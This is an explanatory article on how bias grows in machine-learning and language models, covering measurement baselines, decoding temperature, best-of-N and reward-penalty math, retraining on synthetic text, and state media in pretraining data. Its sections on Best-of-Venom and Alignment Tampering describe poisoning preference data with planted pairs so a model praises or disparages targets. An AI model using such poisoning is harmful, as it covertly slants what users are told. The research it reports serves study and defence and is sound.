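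The older measure could also show a bias toward a group just because that group was common in the data. Men appeared in that dataset about 2.5 times as often as women and made up 56% of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens counted as male. Relative to their numbers, men were less likely than women to appear with an oven. When the model reduced men's share by 10 points, it amplified this bias, but the older measure counted the change as a reduction. The same error could occur with a news archive that contains far more articles about the president than about anyone else. Most of its negative articles may be about the president even if its coverage of the president is gentle.

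### What counts as the right amount of bias?

A picture-labelling model with perfect accuracy has zero bias amplification, because its labels match the true ones. When a language model is asked to assess a mayor, there is no single correct answer, so researchers must choose a baseline for measuring amplification. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much this choice matters.

Researchers tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on sentences linking occupations with pronouns. They compared the same outputs with three different baselines. When they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common in every occupation, amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137. When they used counts from English Wikipedia, part of the underlying model's training data, it fell to 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031. Relative to US labour statistics, the model did not amplify bias.

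Comparing the model with Wikipedia comes closest to testing whether it exaggerates the bias in its data, although Wikipedia was only one of its sources. Comparing it with labour statistics shows whether it exaggerates the actual differences between occupations, and comparing it with equal shares of each pronoun shows whether it treats the pronouns alike. A model that exactly reproduces a newspaper's hostility to a mayor has not amplified it, but readers could still object to the result.

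Wang and Russakovsky make a similar point about programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One widely studied program, COMPAS, showed almost no amplification, but its rate of false alarms differed greatly between two racial groups.

### When the test questions differ from the training text

Even with the right data as a baseline, researchers can get the wrong answer if their prompts differ in kind from the text in that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this problem in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Women appeared in about 25% of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption, but in 10% of the pictures it generated for prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". The program seemed to exaggerate the bias considerably.

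But people often mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Among captions for pictures of mechanics, 68% mentioned gender when the mechanic was a woman, compared with 30% when the mechanic was a man. For engineers, 40% of the pictures whose captions mentioned gender showed women, compared with only 10% of the pictures whose captions did not. The test prompts never mentioned gender, and the program had reproduced the proportion of women in pictures whose captions didn't mention it either.

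The researchers tested 62 occupations with four prompts each and measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures were. They then repeated the comparison with training captions more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any that named the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those that did not mention gender | 8.66 points |
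| Those most similar in meaning to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar to the prompts, with no mention of gender | 4.35 points |

Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification depended on the wording of the prompt. It was 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo". When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, they found minimal amplification.

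They also left out any occupation in which the majority changed from one gender to the other, because their formula would give misleading results for these. If the share of women went from 30% to 70%, for example, the formula would give an amplification of zero, because both shares are equally far from an even split. The published averages therefore cover only occupations whose majority gender stayed the same.

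A sentiment study could also mistake reproduction for exaggeration if it tests a model on one kind of request but compares the result with the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100 examples about a mayor, and 38 of them have hostile answers. Sixty of the requests ask for a tribute, and six of those receive a hostile answer. The other 40 requests are neutral, and 32 of those receive a hostile answer. A model that answers 80% of neutral requests with hostility would match the rate in its neutral examples, but would seem to have doubled the bias when compared with the overall rate of 38%.

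### Why training alone should reproduce a bias

The training objective itself gives a model no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that 60% of the examples continue a sentence about a mayor with "failed" and 40% with "succeeded", and nothing earlier in the text indicates which is coming. If the model gives "failed" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67, and rises to 0.98 at $q = 0.9$. A model that exaggerates the preference therefore predicts its training text less well, and training should pull it back to 60%. A model can amplify the bias only if something interferes with training or changes the probabilities afterwards.

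### Easy cues

A model can exaggerate the bias in its data by relying too heavily on a cue that is easy to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an artificial test of this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided pictures into two classes and inverted some of them, as in a photographic negative. At one setting, they inverted 80% of the pictures in one class and 20% in the other. Inversion had nothing to do with what a picture showed, but a model could use it to guess the class.

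The models consistently amplified partial bias in the training set, usually by more when the bias was stronger. They could not amplify bias when the training set had none or was already completely biased. On one dataset, the models slightly reduced a complete bias, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

In Hall and colleagues' experiments with pictures, the models amplified the bias mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the picture's class, and in those cases the amplification was strong early in training. When the class was easier to recognise, the models at first reduced the bias. A politician's name is about as easy to recognise as an inverted picture, while the difference between fair and unfair criticism is subtle. A lightly trained language model could therefore plausibly link hostility to the name before learning when the hostility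 is appropriate, but the experiments did not test text.

Amplification also varied with model size: it was lowest at medium capacity and higher in smaller and larger models. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model has to use the easy cue because it can't learn much else, while a large one can learn both cues and uses the easy one to become more confident. Bowen and colleagues studied a different question. Their larger models moved further towards a slant, but not necessarily beyond the slant in the data.

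### Too much training on too few examples

Repetition can also make a model more certain than its data justify. If a model is trained many times on the same five articles about a mayor, it can learn to predict each one almost perfectly. Its probabilities then no longer reflect how often critics and supporters appear, and it may answer new questions with the same unwarranted confidence. The overall rate of negative responses needn't change, because a model that is almost certain to criticise the mayor on 60% of questions and to praise him on the rest still averages 60%.

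Hall and colleagues found only a weak link between overconfidence and amplification. They also found less amplification with very small and very large training sets, so having few examples does not by itself guarantee amplification. Amplification varied greatly during training, and the settings with the best accuracy were not quite those with the least amplification. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy alone may therefore end up with more bias than necessary.

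A small sample can also exaggerate bias before training begins. If half of all published articles about a mayor are hostile, a random sample of five will contain at least four hostile ones about 19% of the time. A model that faithfully reproduces such a sample will exaggerate the hostility of the press as a whole. This counts as amplification if the baseline is all published articles, but not if it is the sample.

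### How the choice of words can enlarge a bias

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure, called *decoding*, turns them into text. Developers often adjust the probabilities first with a setting called *temperature*:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for a token and $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens. If a model gives a hostile word a probability of 60% and a friendly one 40%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers, to 0.36 and 0.16. The hostile word's new share is 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. If the program always takes the likelier option, which is called *greedy decoding*, the hostile word appears every time.

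| Probability of the hostile word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 | Always the likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 40% | 31% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.1% | 0% |

A low temperature hides a minority preference because it exaggerates the majority one. A model that gives hostile answers 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 could give none in a test that uses greedy decoding. Another common method, *nucleus sampling*, discards the least likely tokens, so it can also hide a rare slant.

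The effect can build up over an answer. Suppose an answer makes three separate points about a mayor, each with a 60% chance of being critical. Then 65% of answers will be mostly critical, with at least two critical points. At a temperature of 0.5, each point has a 69% chance of being critical, and the share of mostly critical answers rises to 77%. In a real answer the points affect one another, so the increase could be larger or smaller.

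Decoding can even reverse a slant, because it chooses between individual tokens rather than between sentiments. Suppose three hostile opening words, "Critics", "Unfortunately" and "Despite", each have a probability of 20%, and one friendly word has 40%. At a temperature of 1, the model starts with a hostile word 60% of the time. At 0.5, this drops to 43%, and with greedy decoding it drops to zero, because the friendly word is the most likely one.

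Image classifiers usually turn probabilities into labels by picking the likeliest one, which may explain some of the classic results on amplification. Suppose 80% of the training examples about a mayor are hostile, and a model can't tell which questions call for hostility. It will assign a probability of 80% to a hostile answer every time. Sampling from those probabilities gives 80% hostile answers, but always picking the likelier option gives 100%. A model that could tell the questions apart would give 80% either way. Relying on an easy cue, such as the mayor's name, and always picking the likelier option can therefore amplify bias together even when neither would alone.

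Wang and Russakovsky found strong evidence that this final choice matters. In Zhao and colleagues' second dataset, the model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. Without retraining the model, Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off for calling someone a man so that the overall share it labelled as men matched the data. This reduced amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure from 0.040 to 0.001.

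Researchers should sample at a temperature of 1 to find out what a language model has learned, and at the finished product's settings to find out what users will see. Comparing two models at different settings could show a difference in bias that their training didn't cause.

### Tests on language models in 2025 and 2026

In two experiments from 2025, the share of on-topic training text that was false or negative is known, and neither experiment shows amplification. Churina and colleagues' models repeated false facts less often than their training text did, including when only half of that text was false. In Min and colleagues' experiment, every training example about a public figure was negative, but some of the models' answers about that figure were not. This result is weaker evidence, because the share of negative answers could not have exceeded the share in the training examples.

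Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) argue in *Robust Debias* that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social biases in BERT and similar models. They explain that training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a model can do well by learning misleading patterns that hold for the majority. Their alternative gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.

Their standard, however, is equality. An unbiased model should give "his" and "her" equal probability in a sentence about a doctor with no further context. A model can move further from equality during fine-tuning without becoming more skewed than its fine-tuning data. If it gives "his" a probability of 55% before fine-tuning and 70% after training on text that uses "his" 80% of the time, its bias has grown but is still smaller than the bias in that text.

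The pretrained model also affects the outcome. In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of 19 Bengali datasets, producing 38 models that rate the sentiment of texts but do not write them. They tested these models on sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. One pair used two words for "water", one common in Bangladesh and the other in India. A model gave the sentence with the Bangladeshi word a 98% probability of being positive and the one with the Indian word 11%.

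The direction of the bias varied between models. Of the 38 models, 61% gave significantly higher scores to sentences about men and 24% to sentences about women. For nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% Indian ones.

Das and colleagues audited the models' outputs, so these percentages are not amplification ratios. The audit does show that the fine-tuning data alone don't determine the result. In nine of the 38 models, whether a sentence was classified as positive or negative was consistently related to gender. Each of the nine was fine-tuned on a different dataset, and the other pretrained model fine-tuned on that dataset did not show this relationship consistently. Eight of the nine started from a multilingual model and one from a model trained specifically on Bengali. Anyone comparing the outputs with the fine-tuning data would have to account for what each model had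 learned before, or they could mistake an inherited bias for an amplified one.

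## Do preference training and training on model output enlarge a small bias?

Learning to predict a fixed body of text doesn't push a model to exaggerate the slant in it, but preference training and training on *synthetic data* can. In preference training, raters pick the better of a model's answers, and if they favor slanted ones, the effect can build up over many picks. Synthetic data is text written by a model, and a model trained on it learns any distortion in that writing.

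### Choosing the best of several answers

In *best-of-N sampling*, a program generates N answers to a request, a reward model scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can show that answer to the user or train the model on answers selected this way.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers about a mayor are hostile, and the reward model always scores a hostile answer above any other. The winner is hostile unless all N answers lack hostility. Each answer has a 95% chance of lacking it, so the share of hostile winners is

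$$1 - 0.95^{N}$$

For N = 16, the chance that none of the samples is hostile is 0.95^16, or 0.44, so 56% of the winners are hostile. The share is 19% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 32. If the developer trains the model until it matches the N = 16 winners, 56% of its samples are hostile at the start of the second round, and the best of 16 is then hostile practically every time.

A rater with a weaker preference has much less effect. If a rater compares two answers and favours the hostile one 60% of the time, the share of hostile winners rises only from 5% to 6%. A rater with no preference leaves it at 5%, however many answers they compare.

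The formula also holds only if every request has the same 5% chance of a hostile answer. Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 50% chance and the rest have none. The overall share is still 5%, but choosing the best of 16 answers raises it only to 10%, because the other 90% of requests never produce a hostile answer to choose.

### Training with a reward and a penalty

In *reinforcement learning*, developers train the model directly on the reward model's scores. They usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without this penalty, the model being trained might learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

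To see what this does to a slant, divide a model's answers into slanted ones, which all earn the reward $r_s$, and the rest, which earn $r_o$. Let $q$ be the original share of slanted answers and $p$ the share after training. Training looks for the $p$ that maximises

$$p\,r_s+(1-p)\,r_o-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket measures how far $p$ has moved from $q$ and is zero when they are equal, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in $p$ makes no difference to the total, so the derivative is zero:

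$$(r_s-r_o)-\beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]=0$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and removing the logarithms gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times e^{(r_s-r_o)/\beta}$$

The left side is the odds of a slanted answer after training. If 5% of answers were slanted before training, the original odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. If the reward gap is twice the penalty strength, training multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, which raises them to 0.39. The share of slanted answers is then 0.39/1.39, or 28%.

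| Reward gap divided by penalty strength | Slanted share, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 89% |

The first row shows that preference training can also shrink a slant, if raters dislike it.

Reward models usually treat the gap between two answers' scores as a prediction of how often a rater would prefer one to the other. A gap of 1 means that the rater would choose the slanted answer 73% of the time. With a penalty strength of 0.5, that preference is enough to raise the share of slanted answers from 5% to 28%. With a penalty strength of 0.04, a 52% preference has the same effect. A preference too slight to notice in the ratings could therefore produce a strong slant. However, the formula describes the eventual end point of training, and developers often stop well before that.

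### Preference data that favour a slant

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested the effects of deliberately biasing preference data. They tried to make a model mention each of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative tone.

The researchers added their own pairs of answers to two public datasets. In most of the planted pairs, the preferred answer mentioned the target in the desired tone, and the rejected one was an ordinary answer or had the opposite tone. The planted pairs made up 1% of a dataset taken from Reddit and 4.6% of HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. The language model was the 11-billion-weight version of FLAN-T5, and the reward model was the 3-billion-weight version. The researchers first fine-tuned the language model on preferred answers, including the planted ones, then retrained it in three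 rounds on the best of 32 answers to each request.

An attack counted as successful if the desired mentions increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of the winning answers. Eighteen of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset succeeded. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of the winning answers praised the target, although the planted answers made up only 2.3% or 5.1% of the fine-tuning text. Both figures are shares of answers to general requests, so the comparison is fair and shows amplification.

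Negative slants were harder to produce. None reached 95%, and five of the twelve stayed at 3% or less. These rates count unprompted mentions, so a model that rarely brings up Pfizer might still be hostile when a user asks about it. Existing human ratings may explain part of the difference between positive and negative slants. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained without planted pairs preferred the planted positive answers to the original good ones 30.5% of the time and the planted negative ones only 13.9%. But on the Reddit data the negative answers did slightly better, so the ratings can't be the whole explanation.

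Selection also required that some answers already contain the desired mention. Attacks succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. If an answer with the mention always won, one round of choosing the best of 32 would raise its share from 5.3% to 82%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then let a reward model trained on clean data choose among the same answers. It picked few slanted answers until most of the answers mentioned the target. The researchers did not retrain the language model on these choices, so the test doesn't show whether the slant would have faded over several rounds.

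### When the better answers happen to be slanted

Preference training can enlarge a slant even if raters don't like it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee showed in *Alignment Tampering* (May 2026) that the slanted answers only need to be better in other ways. A rater who picks the more helpful of two answers doesn't record why, so if the more helpful answer usually contains a certain slant, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for the slant as well as for helpfulness.

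The researchers built an extreme case by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to give one of two kinds of answer to requests containing the words "can you". One kind was helpful and kept mentioning "AI", and the other was unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. The "bias" in the main experiments was therefore just the presence of the keyword "AI".

For each of 5,120 requests, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the better answer contained the keyword "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the worse answer did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79.4% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. Twenty human raters judged answers to 1,000 requests and produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

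Given similar answers with and without the keyword "AI", the reward model scored the one with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. Training the language model with this reward raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to about 100%. The same happened with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

They also varied how strongly the keyword correlated with quality and measured the effect of choosing the best of 16 answers. The last column shows the result of the earlier formula if an answer with the keyword always won.

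| Model producing the answers | One answer | Best of 16 | If the keyword always won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link with quality, mainly after "can you" | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| Strong link on all requests | 45.4% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| Weak link with quality | 11.0% | 33.2% | 85% |

When answers with and without the keyword were of about equal quality, the share did not grow. The values in the first and third rows are far below those the formula gives, probably because the answer with the keyword wasn't always preferred and because some requests rarely produced the keyword.

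The bias grew even with reward models that did not share it. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, all of which scored answers without "AI" higher when the content was similar. These models still selected more answers with the word, because those answers were better.

When the researchers repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine other biases, all nine grew. These included promotion of Tesla and Nike, populism, and claims that women are superior to men. None was a negative view of a particular person or company, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the bias is about. A political bias could spread this way if, for example, the best-written answers in a preference dataset mostly came from one side.

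### Models without a built-in link

In those experiments, the researchers had trained the model to combine the keyword with quality. To find out whether biased preference data alone would be enough, they fine-tuned two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 10,000 general conversations. They checked that neither model linked the keyword to quality by having one of the outside reward models choose among its answers. As the number of answers rose from 4 to 16, the share of chosen answers with the keyword fell from 15.6% to 13.4% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 14.8% for Llama.

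They then trained reward models on the preference data from the altered model and used them to train the two ordinary ones.

| Model | Answers with the keyword before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The later figures come from the point in training when each model's answers won the most comparisons with its original ones. By the odds formula, Qwen's increase corresponds to a reward gap of 0.9 times the penalty strength, and Llama's to a gap of 0.36 times. If each figure is based on 500 answers, as in the main experiments, Qwen's increase is well outside the margin of error, but Llama's is at the edge of it.

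These two runs used the full set of altered preference data, in which about 41% of the pairs favoured the keyword. The researchers separately tested how few such pairs were enough to produce growth. They mixed pairs in which only the better answer had the keyword into the original HH-RLHF data, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. They then trained a reward model on each mixture and used it for best-of-N sampling. Growth emerged at 5% and was comparable to that with the full altered dataset.

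The 5% result therefore concerns selection among finished answers, and doesn't show that a model would change as much if developers used the same mixture for reinforcement learning. The 5% is also a share of all pairs. The share must have been higher among pairs that differ in the keyword, since most ordinary answers never mention AI. Hahm and colleagues don't establish whether normal training produces a strong link between slant and quality.

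### Retraining on a model's own answers

Training on model output can also enlarge a slant, even when nobody rates the answers. Suppose 60% of a model's statements about a mayor are critical and 40% are friendly. A developer samples new text from it at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likelier options, and trains the next model on that text. If each new model learns the proportions in its training text exactly, the slant grows every time the developer repeats the process.

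Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the odds to the power $1/\tau$, here 1.25. The odds start at 60/40, or 1.5, and after five rounds they are

$$1.5^{\,1.25^5}=1.5^{\,3.05}\approx 3.45$$

This corresponds to 3.45/4.45, or about 78%.

| Rounds | Starting from 60% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 62% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.01% |

The same procedure nearly eliminates a slant that starts at 5%. Low-temperature sampling makes the majority slant in a model's output more common, while selection by a rater can also enlarge a rare one. Either process can therefore enlarge a slight majority, but a rare behaviour should grow only if something favours it.

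At a temperature of 1, the expected share stays the same from round to round, but the actual share can still change by chance. If each round's text includes 50 statements about the mayor and 5% are critical on average, there is an 8% chance that a given round will include no critical statements. A model that learned only from that round's statements would stop criticising him, and its successors would have no criticism to learn from. The loss of rare material is a main cause of *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose quality and variety.

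The calculation treats a statement as a single choice between two options. Real models generate text one token at a time, so a lower temperature can sometimes shrink a slant instead of enlarging it.

### Five rounds of biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin studied gender and occupation in a model repeatedly retrained on its own output. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies at a temperature of 0.9 and retrained it on them, repeating this for five rounds.

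To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they calculated how much the model's accuracy differed between men's and women's biographies. They combined these differences into a single gap, in percentage points, that gives extra weight to large differences and ignores whether they favor men or women.

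In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the other, it was given three human-written biographies and wrote a complete new one. A control model was trained repeatedly on only the human-written text.

| Rounds after the first human training | Human text only | Continued biographies | Complete new biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
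| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | not measured | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The control makes it unlikely that further training alone caused the growth. But with complete new biographies, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to where it had started. By then, the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, where it scored 24.6%. It also chose the right profession only 72% of the time, down from 80%. The gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse at the task for everyone.

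When Proskurina and colleagues instead restarted from the same model each round and changed only the synthetic text, the gaps ended at 17.9 for continued biographies and 18.9 for new ones. The bias in the text was therefore enough to widen the gaps somewhat, even though the model's training did not carry over between rounds.

The results for individual professions are less consistent. With continued biographies, the gap between how well the model recognised women and men grew from 9 to 43 points in women's favour for nurses, and from 22 to 31 points in men's favour for professors. For surgeons, a 4-point gap almost disappeared. For people working as models, the gap switched from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between the last two rounds, so some of these figures are very unstable.

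The researchers argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. In the first round, the gap widened while the MMLU score barely moved, which supports this. The score later fell from 42.1% to 32.1% with training on continued biographies, but it also fell to 34.6% with training on human text alone. The experiment used one very small model and did not measure sentiment.

### Ten rounds of political news

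Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, studied political slant, a bias closer to attitude. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of every article, the next model trained on those versions, and so on for ten generations. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled the political leaning of the synthetic articles.

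The classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any of this training, and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. This rise is surprising because only a third of the training articles came from right-leaning outlets. The share reached 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 generate each passage deterministically, which probably contributed to the growing slant because no random sampling preserved less likely continuations. In the two-option calculation, always choosing the likelier option would turn 60% into 100% in one round. GPT-2 changed more gradually, perhaps because every passage it wrote still followed a piece of a human article. The result shows that a slant can grow over generations, but the speed may differ when developers sample with some randomness or use models much newer than GPT-2.

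The version published in December 2025 adds simulations in which bias grows even without the sampling errors that drive model collapse. Bias also grows without these errors in the retraining calculation above, which assumes unlimited text and perfect learning.

### Does human text stop the growth?

Mixing in new human text should limit the growth of the bias. Suppose half of the training text in each round of the temperature calculation were new human text that is 60% critical. The model would then reach about 63% after five rounds instead of 78%, and it would stay there because the human text keeps pulling the share back towards 60%.

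Wang and colleagues tested Preservation, a method that keeps some of the original human articles in each round's training data. It limited the growth of bias when the first model had learned from the balanced articles, but not when it had learned only from centrist ones. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, they had reported that Preservation and a second method, Accumulation, were both effective. These tests reused old human articles, so the results don't show what effect a supply of new ones would have.

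Proskurina and colleagues did not test a mixture with fresh human biographies either. On average, the model wrote only about 52% of the text in their continued biographies, and people had written the rest. The gap still grew, so a large amount of human wording is not enough by itself to stop the growth. The human openings were the same in every round, and many probably revealed the person's gender, which would let the model add its stereotypes to the part it wrote.

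The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model trained on another's output can exaggerate that model's traits, and that each further round can exaggerate them more. The biographies show that a growing bias can also start to shrink. Alpaca was trained on another model's answers for a single round and was generally no more slanted than that model. A developer who trains once on varied synthetic text faces a smaller risk than one who repeatedly filters and reuses a model's own answers.

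## What does one-sided text in pretraining do to a model?

In most experiments so far, researchers put slanted examples into a fine-tuning set. Pretraining text comes mainly from the open web, where some views are more common than others. Many governments publish large amounts of news for free, while independent newspapers often charge for access or block the programs that collect text for AI companies. A model could therefore learn a government's view of itself without anyone tampering with the data.

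*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, on whether one-sided text in pretraining slants a model. Only the added-pretraining study tests this causal claim directly, because it is the only one that changed what a model learned from.

| Study | Models | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searching an open training dataset | None | A count of matching documents |
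| Completing distinctive phrases | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus | A sign that the models saw the text |
| Added pretraining | Llama 2 13B, repeated with Llama 3.1 8B | Causal |
| Same questions in Chinese and English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus | Causal for the language, correlational for state media |
| Real users' questions in both languages | Commercial GPT and Claude models | The same |
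| Questions about 37 countries | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus | Correlational |

Waight and colleagues ran the commercial tests between November 2023 and February 2025, so the models are now old. They repeated the phrase, language and 37-country studies with newer models for the paper's companion website, and report replicating the results.

### How much state media is in training data?

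China's propaganda authorities sometimes send newspapers a script to print. Waight and colleagues already had, from earlier work, 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the two collections *state-coordinated media*.

They compared these articles with the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset of web pages. A document counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences appeared in a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

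About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, contained some state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. However, most of the matching pages shared only a few passages with the article they matched.

The matches outnumbered copies of Chinese Wikipedia text by 12 to 1 when the researchers searched the web for both in the same way. The ratio was 41 to 1 when they counted only pages on Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison leaves out Wikipedia text copied elsewhere, while including copies of state text from anywhere on the web.

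Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would leave most of the copied text in the data.

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media by website instead. They searched FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models, and extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages. By this count, state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages. The datasets and lists of websites differ, but the two results are compatible, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%.

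State media makes up a much larger share in some languages with little other text online. Li and colleagues count editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as state media, so the last column of this table multiplies their two figures to estimate the share from state-controlled outlets alone.

| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
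|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Controlled outlets therefore rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise in controlled outlets' share of state media after 2024 to independent outlets blocking web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled.

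### Have commercial models memorised it?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state-coordinated text in the output of the companies' models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the original ending.

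The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. With a stricter definition of "nearly the same", the rate for state-coordinated phrases fell by about half.

A model might also complete a phrase correctly because only one ending makes sense. The researchers checked this by looking up how each opening continued in a sample of web pages. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases, but for 6% of the state-coordinated ones. The state-coordinated phrases were harder to guess, so the models had probably seen them in training. But a model can memorise a slogan without adopting its view, so this test does not measure the models' opinions.

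### Adding state news to a model's pretraining

Waight and colleagues tested whether the text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They matched the two kinds of news by broad topic, year and length.

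The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They fine-tuned each version on 6,706 requests and answers, nearly all in English, so that it could respond to questions. They then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

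After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new model won almost 80% of the comparisons. It would have won about half if the added text had made no difference. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also raised the win rate, but by less.

An answer only slightly more favorable to the government counts as a win just as a much more favorable one does, so a win rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the answers praised the government. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately, scripted news still had the largest effect.

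Added pretraining changed some answers a lot. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without added pretraining and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The models differed less on whether local elections in China are fair. All four called them fair, though the model without added pretraining included the qualifier "to a certain extent" and the one trained on unscripted news listed several problems.

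The three copies differed only in their added text, so the experiment is good evidence that scripted news can cause a slant. Repeating it with Llama 3.1 8B gave the same overall result. The experiment is weaker evidence about how much slant a commercial model would acquire.

All the added text in the main run was scripted news, with no ordinary writing about China to dilute it. In CulturaX, by contrast, at least three quarters of the documents on each political subject tested did not match any state-coordinated article. The model was also trained on the scripted news after the rest of its pretraining text, and Waight and colleagues warn that later examples probably have more influence. The amount of text was small, at most 3.3 million tokens for the first 6,400 examples, so a model trained on the same text early in a much longer run might retain little of it.

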